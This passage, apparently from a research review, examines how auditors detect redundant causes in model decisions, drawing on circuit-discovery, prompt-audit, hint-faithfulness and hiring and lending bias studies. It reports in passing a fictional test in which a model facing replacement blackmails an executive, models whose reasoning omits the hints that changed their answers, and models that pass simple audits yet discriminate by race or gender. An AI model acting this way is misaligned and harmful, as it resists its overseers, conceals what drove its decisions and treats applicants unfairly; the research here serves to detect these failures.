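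Chen and colleagues first confirmed the result in a tiny network with two attention heads, which they built to contain each kind of gate. They then searched GPT-2 small for the circuits behind three abilities: completing the Mary and John sentences, choosing a later year for the end of a war, and making pronouns agree with their subjects. They ran three existing search methods, both with noising alone and with noising and denoising combined, at six circuit sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections.

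Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model's performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone, as one would expect if noising had missed some redundant routes. Across 30 random starting points, the circuits from the combined search also differed less from one another than those from noising alone. But the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well by themselves, so a researcher who checked only that would not have noticed the missing routes.

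The researchers classified connections found only by denoising as parts of OR gates. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. These experiments don't show that lending models are similar, but if they were, their OR gates would more often join several carriers of race, as in case 1, than a carrier of race and a lawful reason, as in case 3.

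Real networks also contain relationships that fit none of the three gates. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the values of the 26 heads in the Mary and John circuit with values from contrasting prompts, the margin fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they did the same to all 144 heads. The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name when it isn't.

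### The search for simultaneous causes since 2024

The OR gates are some of the best evidence that simultaneous overdetermination occurs in trained language models. If denoising a connection has an effect, the connection was carrying something in the actual run, so it was not a dormant backup. Yet noising it alone had too small an effect for the search to keep it. The classification depends on cut-offs, however, and a search that finds too many denoising connections can mistake parts of ADDER gates for parts of OR gates. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by making the noising and denoising circuits the same size.

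In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for several circuits in GPT-2 that perform the Mary and John task, and penalised each new one for sharing connections with those already found. Two of the circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each gets every sentence right with the rest of the model switched off.

When the experimenters removed either circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%. This is no better than guessing, because the test only checks which of two names the model scores higher. Accuracy fell this far even though nearly all of the other circuit remained and the two circuits seem to be exactly the case Mueller described, with two causes that are each enough. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or the rest of the model may interfere once one circuit is missing. Either way, a but-for test would identify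 both circuits as causes, which it would not do in case 1.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found strong redundancy in networks trained on the small algorithmic tasks of reversing or sorting sequences. Removing a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as their individual effects predicted. These networks were not large language models.

The evidence for simultaneous causes is much better than it was in 2024. But none of these experiments isolates two components of a large language model that both contribute to an answer, are each enough to produce it, and can each be removed without changing it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, which Mueller co-wrote, still describes overdetermination only as likely to be common.

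### Pinning the backups

In October 2026, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, applied the witnesses of the Halpern-Pearl definition to language models. They patch a set of components M and *pin* another set W, which means holding its members at the values they had in the starting run. W contains only components downstream of M, where compensation could occur. With witnesses, the noising effect becomes

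Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

In cases 2 and 4, pinning the reserve component at 0 stops it from compensating, so noising the postcode component reverses the refusal. In cases 1 and 3 no witness helps, and the experimenter has to put both components in M and noise them together. Without witnesses, though, noising sets can make an idle component look like part of the cause. In case 5 the postcode component is idle, but the refusal disappears only if the experimenter noises both components, as in cases 3 and 4. With the postcode component pinned at 0, noising RL alone removes the refusal. An experimenter needs sets to find causes that act together and witnesses to exclude components that did nothing.

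Since nobody knows in advance which components to patch and which to pin, the paper defines an average over many choices, the *witness-integrated set effect* (WISE):

WISE = E[effect of patching M while pinning W]

Here E is the average over randomly drawn pairs of M and W. Every component outside both sets recalculates freely. The effect inside the brackets can be the noising effect, the denoising effect or a combination.

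Averaging makes the calculation manageable, but it also changes what is measured. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, one suitable witness set is enough to make something a cause. A component whose effect appears only with one rare witness set would therefore count as a cause but have a low WISE score.

In GPT-2, pinning witnesses reverses the ranking of the name movers and their backups. Without pinning, the backups have a noising effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, so a researcher would conclude that the backups were more important. With pinning, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

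| Heads | Noising effect without witnesses | Noising effect with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backups | 0.74 | 0.60 |

This is good evidence that compensation can reverse the result of a but-for test in a trained model, and that pinning can correct it. However, the evidence comes from only one circuit, whose parts researchers had already identified by hand.

### Searching larger models with JuntaLearner

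Even the average takes too long to estimate in a large model, because each component needs many random sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore built a search method called JuntaLearner. It gives every attention head an adjustable score for how likely it is to be included in a set. At each step, it draws several sets, measures the effect of patching each one, and raises the scores of heads in sets with large effects. The sets start large, so that the method can detect heads that matter only in combination, and then shrink to separate the important heads from the others in their sets. In GPT-2, the sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

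They tested it on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 144, 448 and 1,024 attention heads. The five tasks were the Mary and John sentences, agreement between subject and verb, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated list of words, and remembering which object is in which box. They scored the circuits on three measures:

- *Kill* is how much of the model's performance disappears when the experimenter patches the circuit.
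- *Faithfulness* is how much performance remains when the experimenter patches everything else.
- *Net* is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks.

The table gives average scores, which weight small circuits more heavily and have a maximum of 1. Matryoshka Attribution is a rival method trained to find components that preserve a behaviour when everything else is patched.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
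|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each model, task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scores almost the same as noising heads individually. Its clearest advantage is speed on the largest model. There, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for individual noising, but it was slower on the two smaller models. Starting with large sets gave better predicted scores on all three models than training on single heads throughout.

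The standard settings for all three models pin no witnesses, so these results are not evidence for using them. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it raised the net score but lowered the kill and faithfulness scores.

This doesn't refute the use of witnesses either, because none of the three measures tests whether a circuit leaves out the components that did nothing. An auditor needs to leave those out to know what a past decision was based on. When the experimenters calculate kill, they let every head outside the circuit recalculate freely, so a circuit scores well if it includes the backups along with the heads that produced the answer. That is useful for disabling an ability.

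Some of the other methods had negative net scores on some tasks, which means patching their circuits damaged the other tasks more than the one under study. An auditor faces the same ambiguity if a lender's refusals change after a component is removed, because the component may have carried information about race, or it may have been something the model needs for every decision.

### Whether two searches find the same circuit

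An auditor's finding would be more convincing if another auditor could repeat it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on six tasks and five language models. In circuits built from whole attention heads and larger blocks, the same components recurred across examples. Components that appeared in at least half of the examples typically made up 88.6% of the circuit for one example. But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. With one search method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

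Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but typically only 3.9% of an example's circuit recurred in the circuits for at least half of the examples. The search method also affected which components were found. Two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

Different circuits may still be interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits from five language models, all for copying a word from earlier in a text. The experimenters varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but each worked on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating a search on words of the same frequency also gave different circuits.

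Larger changes to the input can affect the computation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people, or in the active or passive voice. Circuits found on one variant worked on the other in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

Given these results, an auditor who found different circuits for Black and white applicants would not have shown that the model treats them differently, unless swapping the circuits changed the decisions. A circuit found on ordinary applications also might not explain the refusal of an unusual one.

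Patching results are generally averages over many inputs, so they may not hold for the unusual applicant. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such results support claims about the average effect of an intervention on the inputs tested, but do not show that a circuit is the only one responsible. A claim about a particular input needs evidence about that input, and a lender's auditor can get some by patching the model while it processes the applicant's own file.

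### From names and grammar to protected traits

These experiments mostly use tasks involving names, grammar, copying and arithmetic, and the models complete sentences rather than make decisions about people. The experiments show what each test can miss in a trained network, but not how often lending or hiring models encode race or sex redundantly.

One data set in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* involves a protected trait. Jesse Vig and colleagues created it in 2020 to study gender bias in language models with activation patching. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it to measure the correlation between how noising and denoising rank the attention heads in GPT-2 small, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

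| Task | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Subject and verb agreement | 0.996 |
| Mary and John sentences, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Mary and John sentences, with three different names in the contrasting prompt | 0.509 |

So a researcher studying gender bias could reach quite different conclusions about which heads matter depending on the direction of patching. This shows that interactions matter in at least one task about gender, but not whether they come from several heads carrying information about gender, from backups or from something else.

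The two versions of the Mary and John task have different correlations because interactions tend to grow as the two inputs become less alike. Vig and colleagues found nearly equal noising and denoising effects on sentences that differed only in a pronoun, such as "she" instead of "he". Applicants of different races may differ in postcode, surname and many other inputs. An auditor who changes all of these together should expect larger interactions, and so has more reason to patch in both directions.

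The Mary and John experiments also don't test the hardest lending cases. The name movers and their backups all carry the same information about which name comes next, so they resemble case 2. In case 4, the reserve component reads a lawful reason instead. To test whether pinning gives the right verdict there, experimenters would need a model in which they already know which component reads a protected trait and which reads a lawful reason.

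## What audits of language models' answers can and cannot detect

Most outside auditors cannot inspect a language model's internals, so they change part of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. This is the but-for test again. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) point out that a changed answer is hard to interpret by itself, because the changed field may hold information relevant to the decision. They compared how much several models relied on such fields with how much the fields actually predicted.

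### Comparing reliance with the evidence

Wu and Xiao asked four language models to choose which of two simulated patients should have priority. The prompt described each patient with numeric fields. Some fields were always informative about the patient's risk. Others, the proxies, tended to be higher in one of two groups that the prompt never mentioned, and the experimenters controlled how informative the proxies were about risk. In the main tests, the prompt also listed 80 other patients with their risk scores, so that the model could work out which fields mattered.

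In each pair, the experimenters replaced all of one patient's proxy values with the values that patient would have had in the other group. *Reliance* is the resulting change in the probability that the model chose that patient. For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian linear regression to the same 80 examples and gave it the same pairs.

With twelve fields, four of them worthless proxies, the regression's average reliance was zero. The language models' reliance was 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

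Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. They fitted a line to each model's results:

model's reliance = α + γ × regression's reliance

A slope γ of 1 would mean that the model adjusted as much as the regression did. The average slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, so when the regression's reliance rose by 23 points, theirs rose by about 1 point. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose answers varied more between runs, had a slope of 0.28 in a repeated test.

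DeepSeek's results show why the size of an effect is not enough to judge it.

| What the proxies predict | Regression's reliance | DeepSeek's reliance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 24 | +24 |
| About a third of the variation in risk | 23 | 21 | −2 |

The evidence justified almost none of the first effect and nearly all of the second, but the two would look similar to an auditor who saw only DeepSeek's column.

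This method could test a lender's claim that its model uses postcode only for what postcode predicts about repayment. But a favourable result would not justify a use that the law forbids outright. If a rule bars using race in any form, a reliance of 21 points may break it, however predictive the proxies are. Wu and Xiao leave that question to the rules of each setting.

Part of the unjustified reliance came from how the prompt displayed the proxies. The experimenters sorted each proxy's values into four bands and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. The ordered labels raised reliance from 10 points to 27 in Qwen and from 2 to 7 in GPT. Reliance also rose clearly in Sonnet, but the rise in DeepSeek was small enough to be chance. A model that treats a higher level as greater need will favour the group with higher levels without inferring who belongs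 to it. Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination would not cover this, since the proxy's link to the group is not why the model uses it.

### When the lawful fields settle the answer

A prompt audit can easily miss reliance on a proxy. In preliminary checks with Sonnet, Wu and Xiao drew pairs of patients without regard to how similar their risks were. In most pairs, the lawful fields were enough to determine which patient came first, so the proxies made no difference to the order. For the main tests, they therefore used equal numbers of pairs with small, medium and large differences in risk.

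The lawful fields in a clear-cut pair are like low income in case 3, so an audit's result depends on what share of its pairs are close. Suppose that changing the proxies reverses a model's choice in 40% of close pairs and in no others. An audit will report an effect of 20 percentage points if half its pairs are close, but only 4 points if a tenth are.

A near-zero effect also doesn't show that a model can't use a field. Wu and Xiao used real hospital records to ask Sonnet which of two discharged patients to call first. Replacing a patient's insurer and admission source with values drawn from the other racial group's distribution changed its choices by only 0.2 points on average. In a second test, they made Medicaid patients riskier in the examples and switched the patient's insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid. This moved Sonnet's choices by 40 points, although the pattern in the examples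 justified only 10. The tests differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't explain why the first effect was so small.

### Auditing one decision at a time

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs evidence about that refusal, not an average. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes an audit that provides it. The auditor lists the protected traits and their known proxies, sets them all to the values of the advantaged group, and scores the application again:

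Δ = original score − score after the changes

The audit flags the decision if the changes move the score across the acceptance threshold. Because the auditor changes the whole list at once, the audit would flag the refusals in cases 1 and 2, where either of two proxies alone was enough for a refusal.

Barach tested the audit on simple statistical models, not language models. One was a logistic regression trained on the Adult census data, with a high income standing in for a successful job application. The audit flagged 8% of its decisions. Rejections that would have become acceptances made up 0.9% of all decisions. One rejected applicant's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the changes. The audit's explanation attributed 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These account for only 21.5 points of the 38.2-point increase, presumably because the explanation comes from a linear approximation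 to the model.

Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts finds 55% of the wrongly rejected applicants, compared with 6% if reviewers choose decisions by group membership. This method is of limited use because anyone who has calculated both scores already knows exactly which decisions changed.

The audit defines bias by the but-for test. Barach also scored each decision by the share of total influence that came from protected features. This method did worse than chance at identifying changed decisions, partly because it gave high scores to applicants whom the model would have rejected anyway. Barach counts these high scores as mistakes, but on the sufficiency account some of them would be correct, as in case 3.

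The audit also misses any proxy that is not on the list. When Barach reversed all the flagged decisions, women's acceptance rate rose from 8% to 45% of men's, still well below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Education and working hours, which the audit treats as lawful, are correlated with sex.

### Hiring and lending audits that also change the model

An auditor with access to a model's internals can try to remove information about race without listing every input that carries it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) combines this method with an ordinary prompt audit, in which language models screened résumés that were identical except for names suggesting a different race or gender. With a short prompt that warned against discrimination, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompt also described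 a real company, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A model can therefore pass a simplified audit and still discriminate in realistic use.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found bias in the same direction across 29 models and 177 occupations, this time with the candidates' demographics stated openly. Models given further training to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often.

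Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy. They took the names off the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Howard or at a mostly white one such as Georgetown. Racial gaps appeared again. They then edited the internal activity v of several open models:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction along which the model's average activity differs between Black and white applicants, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint. The experimenters had found u using other prompts that signalled race by name, but the edit reduced all the gaps to less than 2.5 points, including those caused by colleges. This suggests that names and colleges feed into a shared representation of race in the model, so a single edit can block several signals of race. Colleges can also signal prestige, but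 an edit aimed at race would be less likely to remove a gap that came only from prestige.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) describes the reverse situation, a model that passes the prompt audit but reacts strongly to internal changes. The researchers gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applications with typically white names and 27.1% of those with typically Black names. The researchers then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets, and added multiples of it to that activity while the model processed 32 approved applications with white names. When they added 40 times the difference, almost all the approvals became refusals. A difference calculated from pairs of names within one racial group had much less effect.

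This is good evidence that Gemma has information about race in a form that could affect its decisions, which is enough on the possession account. It isn't evidence that the information affected the original decisions, because nothing in ordinary use multiplies it by 40. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that, in hiring, behavioural tests often underestimate the distinctions inside a model. However, a model may not use those distinctions, as amnesic probing showed in BERT.

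Changing the name changed the decision in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, even though the average gap in approval rates was close to zero. The model approved 12 applicants only with the white name and 10 only with the Black name. The name was a but-for cause of each of those 22 refusals, but the experiment doesn't show whether race or some other feature of the name was responsible.

An audit's result also depends on the wording of the model's instructions. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model search for instructions that would produce a racial gap without mentioning race. One successful version told Gemma to look for "social credibility" in the applicant's presentation, including name and region. Gemma then approved 38% of applicants with white names and 10% of those with Black names.

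### Hints that change the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can also check whether it mentions the forbidden information. Karvonen and Marks did this for 63 résumés on which changing the demographic signals had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

Researchers usually study such omissions with *hints*. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a suggested answer, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the suggestion. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. The table shows how this rule works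 when the hint suggests A.

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Does the hint count as influential? |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | yes |
| B | B | no |
| A | A | no |

In the last row, the model may have ignored the hint, or it may have relied on the hint but would otherwise have reached A by its own reasoning. The experiment leaves out this second possibility, which would be a case of preemption or overdetermination.

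Some experiments exclude cases in which the hint matches the answer the model gave without it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) follows this common procedure. Young chose the hinted answer at random from the three wrong options, so some hints did match. The weakest model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got about 32% of the questions wrong without hints. If its errors were evenly spread over the wrong options, about 11% of its hints suggested the answer it had already given. Outside experiments, suggestions are often correct, so they probably match the model's own answer much more often.

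The rates at which models acknowledge hints apply only to hints that changed the answer. In Young's experiment, these rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Young tried to measure actual use more closely by having other language models judge whether a hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depended on it and didn't just mention it. This is a better test than checking for a keyword, but the judge has only the text as evidence. It is also unclear how to classify reasoning that cites the hint and then gives an independent argument for the same answer. The results depend heavily on the method. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging a professor's opinion in 54% of influenced cases, while a procedure that accepted any matching keyword before consulting other judges gave a figure of 97%.

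Zaman and Srivastava object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits the hint. Written reasoning has to summarise a much larger computation, so it may be incomplete without being misleading. To test this, they generated many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one acknowledged the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance for one model reached about 90% with 16 responses. The chance can be that high even if only 13% of the responses to a question mention the hint, in which case an auditor who reads a single response would usually see no mention of it. For hints hidden in metadata or visual markings, generating more responses hardly raised the chance of an acknowledgement.

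### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) divides faithfulness into three properties. Let P be the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the answer.

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer to someone who has read the reasoning.
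- Necessity: changing C changes A.

Reasoning can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if a model writes a convincing argument for an answer it took straight from a hint, the argument is sufficient but not necessary.

One way to measure the completeness of a model's reasoning is to block its access to the prompt while it produces the answer, and see how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. Blocking access to the reasoning instead measures the reasoning's necessity. But if the prompt and the reasoning are each enough for the answer, neither block changes these probabilities. The reasoning then looks complete and unnecessary, even if the model used both. Measuring the two properties separately is better than using a single score, but both measures are still but-for tests.

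Jia and colleagues also used gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt or the reasoning. They checked all their measures on two models, using only questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. The gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order, but the necessity measure based on blocking reversed it. Redundancy between the prompt and the reasoning might explain the reversal, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Jia and colleagues didn't test the measures on hints that agreed with the model's original answer.

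### Removing one step at a time

An auditor without access to a model's internals can still edit its reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. Their measure of necessity is the share of deletions that changed the answer. Their measure of sufficiency is the share of sentences that led to the same answer when the model received only that sentence with the question. They combine the two:

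score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

When judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% and a sufficiency of 2%, while GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98%. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's "decorative".

They acknowledge that redundant reasoning would look decorative too. If two sentences each support the answer, as the two proxies do in case 1, deleting either one doesn't change the answer. The formula makes this worse because it lowers the score for sufficiency, so the two sentences score 0 × (1 − 1) = 0.

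In reply, they argue that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a film review, which is absurd.

This reply fails because necessity measures changed answers, not disrupted routes. If there are two routes and each is enough, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, so necessity is zero. GPT-5.4's low necessity is therefore compatible with just two routes. Even if the formula were right, it would set a maximum for k, not a minimum, so GPT-5.4 would have *at most* 1,000 routes.

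High sufficiency doesn't settle whether the answer depends on the reasoning either, because the model can still see the review and may be answering from that. In a more informative experiment, Basu and Chakraborty wrote some reviews with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Claude Opus's necessity rose from 3% on single-cue reviews to 35% on conflicting ones, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 8% to 28%. Reasoning that seems to have no effect on the answer when all the evidence points one way can therefore affect it when the evidence conflicts.

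### Resampling the reasoning

Deleting a sentence may also fail to show its effect if the model writes the same thing again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite their reasoning from the deleted sentence onwards, and repeated the deletion whenever the content came back. They call the number of deletions needed to remove the content its *resilience*. They measured the content's effect using only the runs in which it did not reappear. This prevents compensation, as holding a backup component fixed does inside a network.

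One test of the method used a fictional scenario in which a model facing replacement blackmails an executive. Sentences about self-preservation stopped reappearing after one to four deletions, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects. Simpler resampling, which allowed deleted content to return, had shown roughly equal effects for every kind of sentence.

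Macar and colleagues also traced hints that the reasoning never mentioned. They ran a model on each question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without, and kept the 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. Rates are more informative than a single switched answer, but they don't identify which responses the hint changed. If A appears in 40 runs without the hint and 70 with it, the hint accounts for about 30 of the 70.

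For each question, researchers chose one response that gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to stop and reconsider. On the mediation account, the model therefore used the hint, even though searching the response for a mention of it, such as the word "professor", would have found nothing.

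The same thing can happen with race and gender. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B eight of Karvonen and Marks's résumé prompts with different candidate names. The model's reasoning contained ordinary grounds for the decisions, such as a candidate being overqualified. But the name affected which grounds appeared, and these differences statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between Black women and white men. This estimate comes from a regression and was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés, so it is weaker evidence than the copied sentences.

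It still gives an auditor reason to be careful with the lawful reasons a model states. If a candidate's name makes the model more likely to call them overqualified, overqualification is a mediator through which the name affected the decision. Unlike low income in case 3, it is not a separate cause that would have led to the same rejection anyway. An auditor who changes the name but leaves the written reasoning unchanged will miss that effect.

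## How an auditor can tell which kind of redundancy is present

An auditor who can rerun a lender's model and intervene on its components can combine the tests behind the rival accounts into one procedure. For each refusal, the auditor takes four steps:

1. Change one carrier of race, such as the postcode.
2. Change every carrier of race together.
3. Copy the applicant's carriers of race, and nothing else, into the file of a contrasting applicant who has neither proxy and no low income.
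4. Switch off one active component while holding the other component at its actual value, so that an idle reserve stays idle.

| Case | 1. Change postcode | 2. Change all carriers | 3. Insert race alone | 4. Switch off an active component, hold the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | lend | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | refuse | lend | refuse | lend, with R1 (postcode) off |
| 3 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
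| 4 | refuse | refuse | refuse | lend, with R1 (postcode) off |
| 5 | refuse | refuse | refuse | lend, with RL (income) off |

Step 1 gives the same result in every row, so it cannot distinguish the cases. It is still worth doing first, because a changed decision would show that the postcode was a but-for cause, and the auditor would have no redundancy to classify.

Step 2 separates cases 1 and 2, where all the redundancy comes from carriers of race, from cases 3 to 5, where a lawful reason was also enough. Step 3 guards against falsely accusing a lender that looks only at income. That lender would still refuse the applicant after steps 1 and 2, as in cases 3 to 5, but it would lend to the contrasting applicant.

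Step 4 shows whether the two components acted together or one was in reserve. In cases 1 and 3 both are active, so the loan is still refused when the auditor switches off either one alone. In cases 2, 4 and 5 only one is active, and switching it off reverses the refusal. If the auditor let the reserve component respond, case 4 would look like case 3.

Cases 4 and 5 differ only in what the active component reads. The auditor can check this by changing the postcode and seeing whether that component responds. R1 responds in case 4, but RL does not in case 5. Training a probe to find race in the component's activity is less reliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes probes that predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activity. These probes did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes trained on copies of BERT with random weights.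 An auditor who relies on a probe should therefore run the same analysis on randomised copies of the lender's model.

### Why applications and replies cannot separate cases 3, 4 and 5

Only step 4 separates the last three rows, and it is the only step that needs access to the model's components. No cleverer choice of applications can replace it. Let D = 1 if the lender refuses. Substituting the component equations into the decision gives:

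- Case 3: D = P1 OR L
- Case 4: D = P1 OR (L AND NOT P1) = P1 OR L
- Case 5: D = L OR (P1 AND NOT L) = P1 OR L

Any test that chooses each application based on the earlier replies and ends with a verdict will start with the same application in all three cases. It will therefore get the same reply, submit the same next application, and so on until it reaches the same verdict. If the test makes random choices, each verdict has the same probability in all three cases.

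On the mediation account, the lender used the postcode in case 4 but not in case 5. A test that is right about case 4 with probability *q* must therefore be right about case 5 with probability 1 − *q*, so its average accuracy over the two cases is no better than chance. The same argument applies to cases 1 and 2, where D = P1 OR P2.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove more generally that a finite experiment can establish a claim about a model's internals only if every model for which the claim is false would produce distinguishable observations. They built two small networks with identical inputs and outputs, one with units that feed back into one another and one with a simple chain of units. Input and output data gave no evidence about which network was which, however many trials they ran. Recording one interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about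 17 trials, and recording all four units did so in about four.

Those two networks match only if the experimenter reads the output after a fixed delay. Similarly, the proof about lending assumes that the auditor sees only the decision. If an office screens postcodes first and replies as soon as an applicant fails, people refused for their postcode will hear back sooner than people refused for income, so the delay can distinguish case 4 from case 5. This doesn't work for a neural network that takes the same time over every application.

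When several explanations fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. An auditor who has completed only the first three steps should therefore report "case 3, 4 or 5".

### Whether models with the same behaviour can rely on different things

Someone might accept the proof and still deny that the auditor has missed anything. If two models make the same decision about every possible applicant, they may rely on the same information, and the order in which their components act may be just a technical detail.

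In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require any method that divides responsibility for an output among the inputs to give the same answer for two networks that always produce the same outputs. They call this requirement *implementation invariance*. Their reason is that training can arrive at either network depending on its random starting point, and an explanation should not depend on such accidents. Any method that meets the requirement must give cases 3, 4 and 5 the same verdict.

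Lending gives a further argument for this view. Suppose the lender in case 4 swaps its two checks, which turns its model into case 5. No applicant gets a different answer. If the old model broke the rule when it refused poor applicants from the suspect postcode and the new one doesn't, the lender has complied by moving a line of code, without helping anyone. This is a serious objection to the mediation account, but the swap changes the verdict only for the 400 applicants from that postcode who also have low incomes. The lender still refuses the other 50 because of their postcode, and any of the tests will show it.

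One counterargument is that models with the same behaviour can respond differently when edited. Suppose each active component adds 1 to a score, the lender refuses anyone who scores at least 1, and the lender then halves R1's contribution, hoping to reduce its reliance on race.

| Applicant | Case 3 after the edit | Case 4 after the edit | Case 5 after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect postcode only | ½, lend | ½, lend | ½, lend |
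| Low income only | 1, refuse | 1, refuse | 1, refuse |
| Both | 1½, refuse | ½, lend | 1, refuse |

In case 4, R1 still switches off the income component but is no longer strong enough to cause a refusal by itself, so the lender approves poor applicants from the suspect postcode and refuses equally poor applicants from elsewhere.

Trained networks have the same freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that in networks with two layers of weights and no other operations, the hidden layer's activity can take almost any form, even the shape of an elephant, without changing the output. Some of these equivalent networks are much more sensitive than others to small changes in their weights. For example, the weight pairs 1 × 1 and 10 × 0.1 both multiply an input by 1, but adding 0.1 to every weight changes the first product to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and the second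 to 10.1 × 0.2 = 2.02.

Ordinary training produces such differences too. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence of six binary digits had contained an odd number of ones so far. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

These results show what a model would do after an edit, so they don't settle why the lender refused any past applicant. But the same edit affects real decisions differently in cases 4 and 5, which answers the critic who says the difference between them exists only in the auditor's description.

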